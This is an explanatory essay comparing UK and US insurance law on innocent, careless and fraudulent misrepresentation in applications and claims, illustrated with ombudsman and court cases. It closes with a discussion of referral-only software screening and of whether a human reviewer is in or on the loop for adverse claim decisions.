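In a proportionate reduction, the insurer pays a share of the claim equal to the premium it actually charged divided by the higher premium it would have charged. The broker Marsh gives the same formula in *New Regime of Proportionate Remedies* (2016), a guide to the Insurance Act 2015. If the homeowner paid £400 and should have paid £500, the insurer pays 80% of her claim, so she receives £8,000 on a £10,000 claim.

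She paid 80% of the full premium, so she received 80% of the cover. Losing £2,000 on the claim after saving £100 on the premium may sound harsh, but an all-or-nothing rule would have cost her the full £10,000 for the same mistake.

An insurer can combine the reduction with different terms. If the policy had no excess (the part of a loss that the customer bears), but the insurer would have charged a £500 premium and added a £500 excess had it known about the earlier water claim, it would subtract the excess from the £10,000 loss and pay 80% of the remaining £9,500, or £7,600. If it would have excluded water damage, she would receive nothing for the burst pipe, though the policy would still cover a fire.

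The comparison has to use the premium the insurer would have charged when she applied. If the insurer has since raised its prices and would now charge her £800, using that figure would reduce the payment to £5,000 and penalise her for a price rise unrelated to her answer.

After a careless misrepresentation, the insurer may also change the policy for the future or end it on reasonable notice, refunding the premium for the remaining period. It can't end a life insurance policy this way. It also can't include a term in any consumer policy that leaves the customer worse off than the Act would.

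### How much state of mind matters in the United States

The meaning of "innocent" varies with state insurance law. According to an undated trade article, Managed Healthcare Executive's *Rescission practices can protect against misrepresentation*, a minority of states require proof of intent to deceive.

Under New York's general rule, which covers home insurance, the insurer does not have to show that a misrepresentation was intentional. The owner of the three-family house testified that he believed it was legally a two-family house, and the court held that an innocent mistake was enough. In the Utica First case, the customer blamed the insurer's agents for preparing the application negligently, but the court called the customer's intention irrelevant. For policies that pay for hospital, medical, surgical or prescription costs, however, the insurer must also show intent.

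California likewise allows rescission for unintentional concealment under section 331 of its Insurance Code. But under the model jury instruction, the insurer must prove that the applicant knew the facts she left out or misstated. An applicant who doesn't know that her tenant runs a business from the property has not concealed that fact. The insurer also can't rely on an answer if a vague or ambiguous question misled the applicant.

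The notes to the instruction are hard to reconcile on what "knew" means. Under the directions for judges, an applicant has no defence if she knew something but failed to appreciate its significance. The notes also quote a passage from *Thompson* that seems to say the opposite, that an insurer can't rescind if the applicant had no present knowledge of the facts or failed to appreciate the significance of information related to him. A customer who has truly forgotten a claim would argue that she had no present knowledge of it.

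The rules for fire insurance are confusing too. Under the directions, judges should require a wilful misstatement for a standard fire policy. But Mosk (2005), in *Mitchell v. United National Insurance*, held that an insurer could rescind a fire policy for a negligent or unintentional misrepresentation in the application, even though the standard form has a clause about wilful ones. One way to reconcile the two positions is to distinguish an insurer's right to rescind under the Insurance Code from its right to void a policy under the policy's own fraud clause, which also covers dishonesty in claims. In an older California case quoted in the notes, the court drew this distinction and required intent only for the fraud clause.

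In Connecticut, an innocent misstatement is not enough to void an insurance policy. Carlton Fields' *D. Conn. Court* reports on *Union Mutual Fire Insurance Co. v. Krajewski*, in which a contractor had said that he did only masonry, had no subcontractors and used no heavy equipment. He later agreed to rebuild a foundation, fit a new roof and install drainage at a customer's home, and he subcontracted much of the work. When the homeowners sued him, Union Mutual asked a federal court to declare his policy void. The insurer had to prove that he had knowingly made a material misrepresentation. A misstatement due to ignorance, mistake or negligence would have counted as innocent.

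The court found for the insurer without a trial. The ruling is a weak guide to how an honest applicant would fare, because the contractor did not appear. According to Ciollo, who summarised the case for the law firm Morrison Mahoney, only the homeowners opposed the insurer, and they argued that the false answers had not harmed the insurer.

Connecticut's test also protects customers less than the word "knowingly" suggests. Applicants there must read what they sign, and a false answer doesn't count as innocent just because the applicant could have read the form but didn't. In the Ginnetti case, the broker's employee knew about the dogs but ticked "No", and the customer signed without reading that part and lost his cover. Laires also lost, although he said that his broker had filled in the form and had not given him the whole document. Dooley held that it made no difference whether Laires had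 checked the answers. The Ginnetti ruling relies on a 1995 appeal decision, *Pinette v. Assurance Co. of America*, in which the customers also hadn't read the form and the false answer was about loss history.

So Connecticut courts can treat an applicant as knowing that an answer was false even if she didn't know what the answer was. This is closer to a duty of care than to a finding of dishonesty. It is stricter than the UK duty, because a UK court would consider all the circumstances before deciding that signing an application unread was careless. If an insurer used Connecticut judgments as fraud labels to train a model, Ginnetti would be labelled dishonest even though his broker's office knew about his dogs.

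### The federal rule for health insurance

Rescission by health insurers became a national controversy before 2010. *Reform promises end to deadly rescissions* reports that after a Texas woman named Beaton was diagnosed with cancer, her insurer rescinded her policy because of acne and a rapid heartbeat.

Federal regulations now prohibit an insurer or group health plan from rescinding a person's cover unless that person, or someone seeking cover on their behalf, committed fraud or intentionally misrepresented a material fact. The plan's terms must also prohibit the conduct, and the insurer must give at least 30 days' written notice. The rule, *Rules regarding rescissions* (section 147.128 of the Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), still lets an insurer cancel future cover if other laws allow it.

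The regulation includes an example much like the homeowner's omission. An employee joining a group plan fills in a medical questionnaire that asks, "Is there anything else relevant to your health that we should know?" She inadvertently fails to mention two visits to a psychologist six years earlier. She later develops breast cancer, and the insurer learns of the visits around the time she claims. The insurer can't rescind her cover, because an inadvertent omission is neither fraud nor an intentional misrepresentation.

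The example shows how the law treats an inadvertent omission, but not how to tell whether an omission was inadvertent, which is the harder question. The reader is told at the outset that this one was, while a real insurer would have only a questionnaire and a record of two visits. In guidance on plans sold through the federally run insurance exchanges, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2017) said that a single piece of false information may not be enough to show intentional wrongdoing, but several may indicate an intention to defraud. This is sensible, but several errors can also come from one confused applicant or one careless agent.

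### One forgotten claim in four places

Suppose the CUE entry is right, the question was clear, and the homeowner filled in the form herself. The insurer would have charged 500 pounds or dollars instead of 400, and she claims 10,000 for the burst pipe.

| Place | If she forgot the old claim | If she hid it |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 10,000 if she took reasonable care, 8,000 if she was careless | Nothing |
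| Connecticut | 10,000, if the court accepts that the mistake was innocent | Nothing |
| California | Possibly nothing; she could argue that she did not know of a claim she had forgotten | Nothing |
| New York | Nothing, if a higher price makes it a different contract | Nothing, on the same condition |

A customer who was careless but honest receives part of her payment in the UK, whereas she might receive all of it in Connecticut and none in New York.

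If the underwriter would have refused her because its guidelines ruled out anyone with a recent water claim, a careless omission would cost her the whole 10,000 under the UK law, and she would get back only her premiums. The New York insurer would then clearly meet its test too. What the underwriter would have done can therefore matter as much as the customer's honesty.

The result can depend on who filled in the form. If a broker wrote "no" and the homeowner signed without seeing the question, she could lose in Connecticut. Some American states refuse rescission if the customer gave the agent truthful answers, while others hold her to what she signed. Even in Connecticut, according to *Republic Franklin Ins Co v. Quiroz* (2017), the state supreme court refused rescission where the insurer's own agent had filled in the form and the customer had never adopted the answers.

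The UK Act has rules for deciding whose agent the intermediary was. An agent acts for the insurer when collecting information from the customer with the insurer's express authority. In most other cases, the Act presumes that the agent acts for the customer. Evidence that the agent charged the customer a fee or searched the market fairly would support that presumption, while evidence that it sold only one insurer's policies would count against it.

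The legal treatment of the missing psychologist visits depends heavily on the type of policy. If they had been missing from a New York life insurance form, neither the federal health rule nor the state's intent requirement for medical cover would apply. In deciding materiality, New York law treats a false denial of past treatment on such a form as a denial of the illness that led to it. If the customer or her family then blocked full proof of the illness, the court would presume that the answer was material. Connecticut can be just as strict. In *Quinn v. Federal Kemper Life Assurance Company*, a federal appeals court held that an applicant had knowingly misrepresented a past hospital stay "as a matter of law" because he was bound by the form he had signed.

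In the UK, an insurer that asked only whether there was "anything else relevant" would have a weak case. The question is neither clear nor specific, so the customer could more easily show that she took reasonable care, and the court would not presume she knew the visits were relevant. A court would be more likely to find her careless if the form had asked, "Have you seen a psychologist or psychiatrist in the past ten years?"

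### Which elements software can check

Software can do most of the checking of whether an answer was false. It can compare the answer with the Claims and Underwriting Exchange (CUE) or a medical record, provided that it has the exact question the customer saw and someone has confirmed the record. An insurer that keeps the answers but not old versions of its forms may be unable to show which question a customer answered "no" to.

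Software can also run the corrected application through the underwriting rules from the day the customer applied and report that the premium would have been £500. This is quicker than asking an underwriter and probably more reliable than her memory of two-year-old prices. A search of similar applications could show whether staff followed the written rule. If the insurer had accepted thirty of its last forty applicants with one water claim at the ordinary price, a guideline to the contrary would be poor evidence of what it would have done with this one. But software could not have filled in the second questionnaire in the Laires case, and it can't safely predict a decision that depended on an underwriter's judgment.

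Records of how the customer completed the form help in assessing the other elements. They may show a deleted answer, like the one on the comparison site. They may also show that a broker's account submitted the form or that "no" was already selected when the page opened. Either would be a reason to question the broker or the insurer as well as her.

In New York, a home insurer need not show that the customer was careless or dishonest, so software could check most of what the law requires. The difficulty of judging intent is therefore a weaker argument for human decisions there. The case for them depends more on doubts about the record, the wording of the question and the insurer's account of its own practice, and on whether it is fair to rescind an honest person's policy simply because the law permits it.

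Before a UK insurer or an American health insurer can decide the case, someone has to ask what the applicant remembered, how she understood the question, who was helping her and whether anything made the form harder for her than for most people. Her answers may leave the insurer unsure whether she forgot the old claim or hid it. If she failed to take reasonable care and the false answer affected the premium, a UK insurer that can't show the misrepresentation was deliberate or reckless must treat it as careless and pay her the £8,000.

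## False statements in a claim: telling a mistake from fraud

When a customer makes a false statement in a claim, the question is whether she tried to deceive the insurer, usually to gain something it did not owe, and no longer what it would have charged had it known the truth. UK law has no partial payment here like the £8,000 paid after a careless answer on an application. A customer who makes an honest mistake, even a careless one, can still recover her real loss, while one who dishonestly inflates the claim can lose the whole claim.

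The homeowner with the burst pipe sent a receipt for her watch. If the insurer finds the same receipt in an earlier claim, she may have claimed for a watch she never owned, or she may have sent the wrong receipt by mistake. Two recent disputes, one British and one American, began with a match like this.

### The £250 pendant

The British case is the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5889886* (2026), a decision on a complaint against Intact Insurance. The service is a free alternative to the courts for disputes between customers and financial firms. Burglars had broken into the home of Mr and Mrs A and taken jewellery worth over £14,000. Intact accepted that the burglary had happened, sent a contractor to mend a broken window, and appointed a specialist to deal with the jewellery.

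Mrs A had to prove that she owned 24 items. The specialist found that someone else had used one of her receipts, for a £250 pendant, in a claim five years earlier. Intact refused Mrs A's claim and cancelled her policy from the date it received the receipt.

Mrs A said she had bought jewellery in the Middle East over the years for herself and her family. When her daughter-in-law had a burglary of her own, Mrs A scanned the pendant receipt for her and kept the original. Five years later she had forgotten this and sent the same receipt with her own claim. She said she had bought two pendants and was claiming only for hers.

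The ombudsman, Elizabeth Grant, asked whether it was more likely than not that Mrs A had committed fraud, the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases. Intact had to show that she was intentionally dishonest and was trying to get something she wasn't entitled to. The test of dishonesty is whether ordinary reasonable people would consider her behaviour dishonest. They could hardly judge that without knowing what she believed when she sent the receipt. They might well consider someone who sent the wrong receipt by accident careless rather than dishonest.

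Grant accepted that Intact had reasonable concerns, but she saw no persuasive evidence of fraudulent intent. She thought it would have made no sense for Mrs A to risk the whole claim for a £250 pendant, and that a mistake was equally possible. That was enough for Mrs A to win, because the insurer has to prove fraud and fails if the evidence is evenly balanced.

She told Intact to reinstate the policy and settle the claim under the remaining policy terms, with simple interest at 8%. Intact could leave out the pendant if nobody could validate it. It also had to delete every reference to the cancellation and any fraud markers, and pay the couple £200 for the trouble and upset.

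The argument from motive is good, but weaker than it looks. The pendant made up less than 2% of the value of the jewellery. If Mrs A would lose the whole claim by getting caught, adding £250 to an honest claim of £13,750 would pay only if she thought the chance of getting caught was below about 1.8%. But plenty of people might think it that low, since few customers know that an insurer can find a receipt from another person's claim five years ago. And if a false item were always excused for being small, customers could always exaggerate by small amounts without risk.

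Her story could also have been checked easily against the name on the old claim file. If it was true, the earlier claimant was her daughter-in-law, so a stranger's name would have disproved it. The decision does not record whether anyone checked.

### What "more likely than not" requires

Ombudsmen describe the standard of proof for fraud in two ways that seem to conflict. One is that fraud need only be more likely than not. The other appears in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5957962*, a decision about Tesco, in which the ombudsman expected "clear strong proof" and said a list of concerns and discrepancies would rarely be enough.

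The two are consistent because most claimants are honest. With a base rate of 1%, evidence has to be about a hundred times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones before fraud becomes as likely as not. The invented model's flag was only 40 times as common, so on its own it would not meet even the ordinary civil standard. Suppose, again with made-up rates, that one in 20 fraudulent claims contains a reused receipt, compared with one in 2,000 honest claims. Finding a reused receipt would then raise the chance of fraud to about 50%. Ombudsmen don't make such calculations, but the example shows that a striking coincidence may not be enough to prove fraud.

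The customer also has to prove that she suffered the loss, which is a separate question from fraud. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5823895* (2025), a decision about Lemonade's European insurer, a tenant was abroad when someone stole from his flat. He sent a list of missing items, but the council's photographs showed that several of them were still there. He had receipts for some of the others, but they didn't show that the items were in the flat when he left. He then gave up the tenancy before a loss adjuster could visit. The ombudsman let the insurer's refusal stand because the tenant hadn't shown what the thief took, and made no finding that he had lied.

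An ombudsman can uphold a complaint without making the insurer pay the claim. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4016231*, the ombudsman upheld a complaint against Admiral and ordered it to refund premiums and pay £250. Admiral did not have to pay for the theft, because the customer hadn't done enough to show what he had lost.

An insurer that suspects fraud but can't prove it may be tempted to refuse the claim on easier grounds. Insurance News' *British insurers ‘must prove’ fraud suspicions* reports that the ombudsman service warned insurers about this in its 2013/14 review, after seeing cases in which they had used non-disclosure this way. Lack of proof is a good reason not to pay for an item, but it doesn't justify a fraud marker.

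### The three handbags

The American dispute is at an earlier stage. The National Law Review describes a complaint by two people who live together and say that burglars robbed them in 2024, and again in 2025 at a different address. Lemonade paid their first claims, which included three designer handbags. In 2025 the two claimed from Lemonade under separate policies for more than 90 items, including the same three handbags.

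Lemonade refused to pay, saying that one of the two policyholders had materially misrepresented her claim by submitting documents from the earlier claim. It declared the cover void under both policies. The policyholders say that they often buy designer goods and mixed things up, that Lemonade gave them no chance to correct the error, and that it wrongly held one of them responsible for what the other had done.

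These are allegations, and the National Law Review mentions no answer from Lemonade and no ruling. The complaint does not allege that an AI tool made the decision. About 55% of Lemonade's claims were automated as of 2025, but that figure does not show how Lemonade handled this one.

A court would want to know exactly what the policyholders mixed up. They may have owned similar bags and attached the wrong receipts, in which case the sum they claimed could still be right. Or they may have listed bags that had already gone in 2024, which would increase the claim even if it was an accident. They sent the documents to the same insurer that had seen them only a year before, which counts in their favour because a fraudster would expect Lemonade to keep its files. On the other hand, three designer handbags can be worth far more than a £250 pendant.

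American property policies often have a "concealment or fraud" clause for such cases. Lemonade has published a sample renters policy for Colorado from 2023 that contains one, though the two policyholders may have had different terms. Under the property section, nobody insured under the policy has cover if any insured person has done one of three things:

- intentionally concealed or misrepresented a material fact
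- engaged in fraudulent conduct
- "made false statements" relating to the insurance

The last item does not mention intent or materiality, so read literally, it would let Lemonade refuse a whole claim over one honest mistake with a receipt. The clause's title and its other two items suggest deliberate deceit, and a court could well read the third the same way. In the older California case on fraud clauses, the court required intent. The sample policy also requires the customer to swear to her loss only to the best of her "knowledge and belief", which would be an odd standard if she could lose the whole claim over an innocent mistake.

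People who did nothing wrong can also lose cover under the clause. If one spouse lies about a stolen necklace, both lose their cover for the burglary. The liability section of the same policy bars only the person who made the false statement, so the innocent spouse would still have cover if a visitor fell on the stairs and sued. The property clause applies to everyone insured "under this policy", so it would not on its own let Lemonade void a housemate's separate policy unless the person who made the false statement was also insured under that one.

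A small item can put a large claim at risk under these clauses. JD Supra's *American Nat'l Prop. & Cas. Co. v. Felix* describes a 2018 case in Pennsylvania in which an insurer refused an entire fire claim because it concluded that a purse and a pair of earrings had not burned. The customer's former fiancée had given the insurer information, including messages in which he asked her where the purse was and pressed her to send photographs. He accused the insurer of refusing cover in bad faith. Messages like these, if genuine, are far better evidence of intent than a repeated receipt because they show what the customer knew, though a former partner may have her own reasons for talking to an insurer.

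### A fraud finding that stood

In another British case, *DRN-5767491* (January 2026), the Financial Ombudsman Service let the insurer's finding of fraud stand. Water had leaked into a coffee shop from the flat above in May 2024. The owner, Mr M, claimed for damaged contents through a loss assessor, an expert who acts for the customer. The insurer, U K Insurance (UKI), sent a loss adjuster, who acts for the insurer.

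Many of the items on the list turned out to be undamaged, including a freezer, two drills and coffee worth about £7,200, which the shop had salvaged and used. Mr M had also claimed for sealed bottles of alcohol that he said he had thrown away, but UKI thought he could still have served from them even if the labels were damaged. Using a later version of the list, UKI calculated that he had exaggerated the claim by 112.4%. If UKI measured this against the revised total, more than half of the original claim was not owed.

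Mr M disputed the figures and said he had made an innocent mistake. The leak had caused chaos, he had thrown many things away, and he had expected the two sides to revise the list together. He said he had bought a new desk to replace a ruined one, and the loss adjuster had mistaken the new desk for the old one. A repairer had confirmed that a laptop on the list was beyond repair.

Some of this is believable, since a person in a flooded shop might well list everything that got wet and sort it out later. The ombudsman, Ifrah Malik, gave most weight to what happened afterwards. Mr M missed one interview with UKI and did not disclose that the shop had salvaged the coffee until the next one, on 15 October. By then the coffee had been on the claim for about five months while the shop was using it. Employing a loss assessor did not relieve him of the duty to keep the claim accurate.

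Malik accepted that nobody could be certain Mr M had meant to exaggerate, but certainty is not required. She asked whether UKI could reasonably conclude that, more likely than not, he had, and found that it could. In the pendant case, Grant had asked more directly whether the evidence showed fraud. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6038811*, about a travel claim to Great Lakes, the ombudsman expressly declined to decide whether the customer had lied and considered only whether the insurer's refusal was reasonable. So when a complaint fails, the insurer may still be the only one to have decided that the customer was dishonest.

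### Which evidence bears on intent

The three disputes over receipts and stock differ in ways that help to separate a mistake from a lie.

| | Intact | Lemonade (as alleged) | UKI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | One reused receipt | Documents for three handbags from an earlier claim | Many undamaged items |
| Size | £250 out of over £14,000 | Three of more than 90 items | Exaggeration of 112.4%, by UKI's count |
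| Explanation | She forgot that she had sent her daughter-in-law a scan of the receipt | They mixed up a large collection | He expected to revise the list later |
| Correction | She explained when Intact raised it | They say they had no chance | At an interview five months after the claim |
| Result | Intact had to reconsider and pay | No reported ruling | Refusal stood |

The size of a false statement matters partly because it affects motive, but the number of false statements matters more. Honest people sometimes submit one wrong receipt among 24 items. False statements about a freezer, two drills, a filing cabinet, a coffee machine, some alcohol and a large stock of coffee are harder to explain as separate accidents, though one mistaken idea about how claims work could account for all of them. Mr M in effect argued this, but his defence failed because he went on claiming for coffee that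 he knew was fine.

Honest mistakes should also go in both directions. A confused claimant will sometimes leave out an item she lost or undervalue it, while the errors in an inflated claim nearly all favour the claimant. An investigator who looks only for overclaiming will miss this difference.

Past behaviour can also help. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4575855*, a couple argued that nobody would make a fraudulent claim for two fairly cheap items in a claim for around £60,000. They added that one of them, Mr Z, had once discovered that an item on an earlier claim had not been stolen and had told the insurer at once. The ombudsman provisionally found in their favour. A voluntary correction is better evidence of honesty than years without a claim, because it shows that the person told the truth when they could have gained money by lying.

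Documents can sometimes show intent by themselves, because some false documents are hard to create by accident. Insurance News reports an Australian dispute in which a customer claimed the full $100,000 insured under his policy for a theft and supported the claim with eight invoices. The insurer, QBE, found from their metadata that someone had made them with an online tool on just two occasions, well after their printed dates. The customer said they were duplicate copies, but the Australian Financial Complaints Authority did not believe him. It let QBE refuse the whole claim, even though he had suffered some covered loss.

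### A chance to explain

The ombudsman service's 2013/14 review also advised insurers to let customers explain inconsistencies, because there may be an innocent reason for them. This is fair to the customer and gives the insurer facts to check. Mrs A's explanation included a name, a date and a second pendant, which Intact could not have learned about from the receipt.

Insurers give customers this chance in practice. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6215321*, ERGO thought that photographs in three water-leak claims had already appeared in claims to the customer's previous insurer. It wrote to her setting out its concerns and said it would consider her reply before deciding what to do. It later refused the claims and cancelled the policy. Great Lakes likewise found that a premium-brand keyring had featured in an earlier claim that its customer had not disclosed, and asked her why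 it was in the new one.

Customers need to know what the insurer suspects before they can answer it. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5824761*, a Zurich customer complained that the company had voided a policy without explaining what it considered fraudulent. The customer also said that Zurich did not answer repeated questions about whether it had sent data to a fraud database. If that account is right, the customer could have said little of use in reply. A letter that encloses the two matching receipts gives the customer a much better opportunity to respond than one that asks only for "any comments on our concerns".

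One argument against being too generous is that if customers could always withdraw a false item once the insurer had found it, padding a claim would carry no risk, and some people would try it every time. But the insurer can hear an explanation without accepting it. It can also ask an open question first, such as where and when the customer bought the pendant, and show her the match afterwards. This gives a dishonest customer less opportunity to fit her story to the evidence, without disadvantaging an honest one.

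A customer's failure to correct a false statement is stronger evidence of dishonesty if the customer understood that there was a chance to correct it. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5752142*, about a claim to Lloyds, Mr E had recently left hospital and English was not his first language. He had given false information in a meeting, on the phone and by email. The ombudsman thought he had had several chances to correct it and found that Lloyds had shown he was probably dishonest. Repetition alone is weaker evidence than it appears, because a person who has misunderstood a question will give the same wrong answer each time. It is stronger evidence if someone has reworded the question or asked it through an interpreter.

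### What a fraudulent claim costs in the UK

Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer doesn't have to pay a fraudulent claim and can recover anything it has already paid on it. The insurer can also give notice that it is treating the policy as having ended at the time of the fraudulent act. It may then keep the premiums and refuse to cover losses that happen after the act, but it must still honour the policy for losses that happened before.

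The timing therefore differs from avoidance for a false answer on an application, which undoes the policy from the start. According to the *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015), the fraudulent act is the behaviour that makes the claim fraudulent, which may come after the claim is made. Suppose the homeowner honestly reports the burst pipe on 1 March and adds an invented watch on 10 March. She loses the whole burst-pipe claim, including the carpet. A kitchen fire on 5 March would still be covered, but one on 20 March would not be if the insurer ended the policy from 10 March.

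The Act also protects innocent members of group policies, such as an employer's scheme for its staff. If one employee makes a fraudulent claim, the insurer can act only against that employee's cover. This is more lenient than the property clause in Lemonade's sample policy, though the arrangements are different.

The Act leaves the definition of fraud to the courts. The notes cite as an example *Derry v Peek* (1889), in which the House of Lords held that a statement is fraudulent if the person making it knows that it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. A customer who writes down an invented price without caring whether it is right can therefore commit fraud, while one who tries to remember the price and gets it wrong does not.

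### A lie about a valid claim

Some customers lie about losses that their insurer would have to cover anyway. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Versloot Dredging BV v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016). Water had flooded the engine room of the ship *DC Merwestone* and ruined its main engine, and the owners claimed €3,241,310.60. They told the insurers' solicitors that, according to the crew, an alarm had sounded at noon but nobody could investigate because the ship was rolling in heavy weather.

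The crew had not told them this. The owners made it up to strengthen the claim, get paid sooner and draw attention away from any defects they might be responsible for. The lie turned out not to matter, because the policy covered the real cause of the loss. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal still held that the owners lost the entire claim because they had lied.

The Supreme Court disagreed by four to one, calling such a statement a collateral lie. Lord Sumption's test, which Brick Court Chambers (2016) quotes, is whether the claim "would have been equally recoverable whether it was true or false". If so, the customer gains nothing from the lie, and the insurer pays only what it already owed. Lord Hughes added that losing the whole claim would be disproportionate, and that a liar suffers in other ways when found out.

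Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked whether the lie significantly improved the claim's prospects when the owners told it, regardless of what a court discovered years later. This test has some merit, because a customer who lies often does not know whether her claim is good, and the lie may stop the insurer from finding out that it is bad. But under his rule the owners would have lost more than €3 million that they were owed, and even without that rule, an insurer that catches a lie can distrust everything else the customer has told it.

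The ruling fits the second part of the test in the pendant case, which requires the customer to be trying to get something she wasn't entitled to. But it may not help every business, because commercial policies, unlike consumer ones, can replace the Act's rules on fraudulent claims with their own, as CMS notes. The coffee shop's policy let UKI refuse a claim if the customer used "fraudulent means or devices", and courts used to call collateral lies fraudulent devices.

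Suppose that the burst-pipe homeowner's carpet and laptop were together worth £9,400 and the watch £600, that her application was accurate, and that the policy has no excess.

| What the evidence shows about the watch | What a UK insurer owes her |
|---|---|
| She owned it and sent the wrong receipt | £10,000 if she can prove ownership in another way, otherwise £9,400 |
| She owned it, had lost the receipt and forged a new one | £10,000, if a court finds that she owned it |
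| Nobody can establish whether she owned it or meant to deceive | £9,400 |
| She never owned it, and knew that | Nothing |

A customer who forges a receipt may be owed more than one who can't prove she owned the watch, even though a forged receipt looks much worse than a reused one. In practice, the forger would struggle to persuade anyone after the forgery came to light. A landlord's agent made a similar defence in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4834764*. He admitted sending Ecclesiastical falsified invoices after a leak, but said he was not seeking any extra benefit. The insurer believed the invoices overstated the cost of the work. Under the Supreme Court's test, much would depend on what the landlord had actually spent.

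Edited photographs raise the same problem. A customer might use an AI tool to brighten a dark picture so that real water damage shows, or to add water damage to a picture of a dry laptop. An image check could flag both pictures as altered. Somebody would have to examine the laptop to find out whether it had water damage.

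## What referral-only means, and where the decision is taken

In a referral-only design, an image check that detected an edited photograph would pass the laptop claim to someone who could have the laptop examined, and that person would decide whether to pay. An insurer could instead set the check to refuse the claim as soon as it detected the edit.

### What the software may and may not do

Under a referral-only design, the software may fast-track a claim in which it finds nothing wrong, flag one that needs a closer look, ask the customer for documents, or refer the case to a person. It must not refuse or reduce a claim, avoid or cancel a policy, report a customer to the authorities or enter a fraud marker.

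In referral-only screening, a claims handler may choose which flagged claims to refer, as at Zurich, or the software may refer them all. The software might also draft a refusal letter for a person to approve. All these designs fit the definition because a person takes every adverse decision. However, a reviewer who starts with a drafted refusal letter may find it harder to read the file with an open mind.

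Customers can also lose claims that nobody has refused. If the software gives the homeowner 14 days to send a receipt and closes the file when she doesn't reply, she gets no money, even though the insurer has recorded no refusal. A referral-only design therefore has to treat closing a claim as an adverse decision.

### Approving a refusal, or only being able to stop it

People use "human in the loop" for very different arrangements, so the phrase alone doesn't tell us who decides. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes these arrangements by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without her, and on the loop if it produces a decision by default and she can only prevent, change or override it. On an older scale of automation, approving a computer's suggestion is only one level away from having a limited time to veto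 it, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between those two levels.

Suppose the software proposes refusing the burst-pipe claim and gives a reviewer 14 days to object. She is on leave, nobody covers for her, and the refusal letter goes out on day 15. The system was not referral-only, because it refused a claim. The reviewer was only on the loop, even if she read every other claim that month. If the letter had needed her approval, she would have been in the loop and the claim would have waited.

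| What happens if nobody responds in 14 days | The reviewer's position | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The software refuses the claim | On the loop | The customer, who loses the payment |
| The claim waits | In the loop | The customer, who may wait for months |
| The software pays the claim | On the loop | The insurer, which may pay a fraudster |
| The software sends the claim to a supervisor | In the loop | The insurer, which has to find the staff |

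Of these, only automatic refusal breaks the referral-only rule. Automatic payment also leaves the reviewer on the loop, but it doesn't hurt the customer. So the design needs a person in the loop only for adverse decisions.

Such a claims process as a whole fits neither of Baum and Laux's definitions, because the software pays clean claims on its own while flagged claims wait for a person. Baum and Laux accept that the classification depends on which process is considered. An insurer that advertises a human in the loop should therefore say which decisions this applies to.

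A person in the loop can fail to protect anyone. A reviewer who must approve every refusal, and approves 400 in a four-hour shift, has 36 seconds for each. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as being in the loop however routine it is, but they deny that rubber-stamping amounts to oversight. They think a well-prepared person on the loop may do more good than a perfunctory one in it. This is plausible for faults that affect many claims at once, but a supervisor who checks one refusal in twenty does little for an honest customer among the other nineteen.

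### Who decides what

Companies divide the work differently, but the usual roles are these:

| Who | What they decide | Power over the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | Whether to pay, ask for more or refer | Usually takes the decision to pay or refuse |
| Underwriter | Whether to offer cover and on what terms | Says what the insurer would have done with a true answer, which can decide whether it may avoid the policy |
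| SIU investigator | What the evidence shows and whether to suspect fraud | Usually advises the claims handler |
| State fraud bureau (US) | Whether to investigate a reported customer further | None |
| Ombudsman (UK) | Whether the insurer treated the customer fairly | Can let a refusal stand or tell the insurer to think again or pay |
| Court | What the insurer owes or, in a criminal case, whether the defendant is guilty | Can order payment |

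The person who signs the refusal may not have decided that the customer lied. If an investigator reports that a homeowner claimed for a watch she never owned, a claims handler may simply adopt the finding. If the investigator had simply adopted the software's suggestion, both people would have approved the refusal without asking whether it was right. To find out where the decision was taken, one has to ask who last considered an innocent explanation and was free to accept it.

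### California's steps from red flag to official report

California requires every insurer it admits to have an SIU, and it regulates the steps between a first suspicion and a report to the state. Its current rules took effect in October 2020, and the wording used here is from late 2024.

The process starts with a red flag. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Definitions*, this is a fact, circumstance or event that supports an inference that one or more people may have committed fraud. The Code's *Detecting Suspected Insurance Fraud* makes the staff who handle claims and applications responsible for spotting suspected fraud and referring it to the SIU. They work from a written list of red flags for each type of insurance.

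The SIU must then investigate every credible referral, including "automated or system-generated referrals", under the California Code of Regulations' *Investigating Suspected Insurance Fraud*. One red flag is enough to make a referral credible. The SIU need not open an investigation if a preliminary review makes it reasonably clear that suspected fraud does not explain the red flag, but it must record its reasons. If the old water claim on the homeowner's record counted as a red flag, a California insurer could not ignore it. But if her former insurer confirmed that the claim belonged to a flatmate, the SIU could record that and not open an investigation.

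A full investigation includes an analysis of the file, interviews with potential witnesses, database searches and a written summary. The summary must answer five questions: what facts raised suspicion, what the alleged misrepresentations were and who made them, why they were material, who witnessed them, and what documents record them. None of them directly addresses whether the customer could have made an honest mistake. The definition of suspected insurance fraud doesn't mention intent either, and covers "any misrepresentation of fact or omission of fact". An investigator could therefore answer all five questions about a homeowner who had forgotten an old claim.

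*Referral of Suspected Insurance Fraud*, in the California Code of Regulations, requires the insurer to report the case to the state's Fraud Division if the facts create a reasonable belief that someone may have committed fraud. That belief must be objectively justified by facts the insurer can state and rational inferences from them. A fraud score of 74 would hardly justify it alone, but the mismatches that produced the score might.

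The California Insurance Code gives the insurer 60 days to report after the SIU completes its investigation and the insurer determines that it reasonably suspects fraud. The regulation is a little looser about completion, requiring the insurer to investigate as much as is reasonable before reporting and to state in the report whether more investigation is needed.

The California Department of Insurance's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2019), which explains the current rules, describes a problem with incomplete and premature reports. Some companies had sent cases to the state and to their own SIU at the same time. The department wrote that a reasonable belief "necessarily requires an investigation by the SIU". An insurer whose software reported flagged customers directly would also be reporting them before that investigation.

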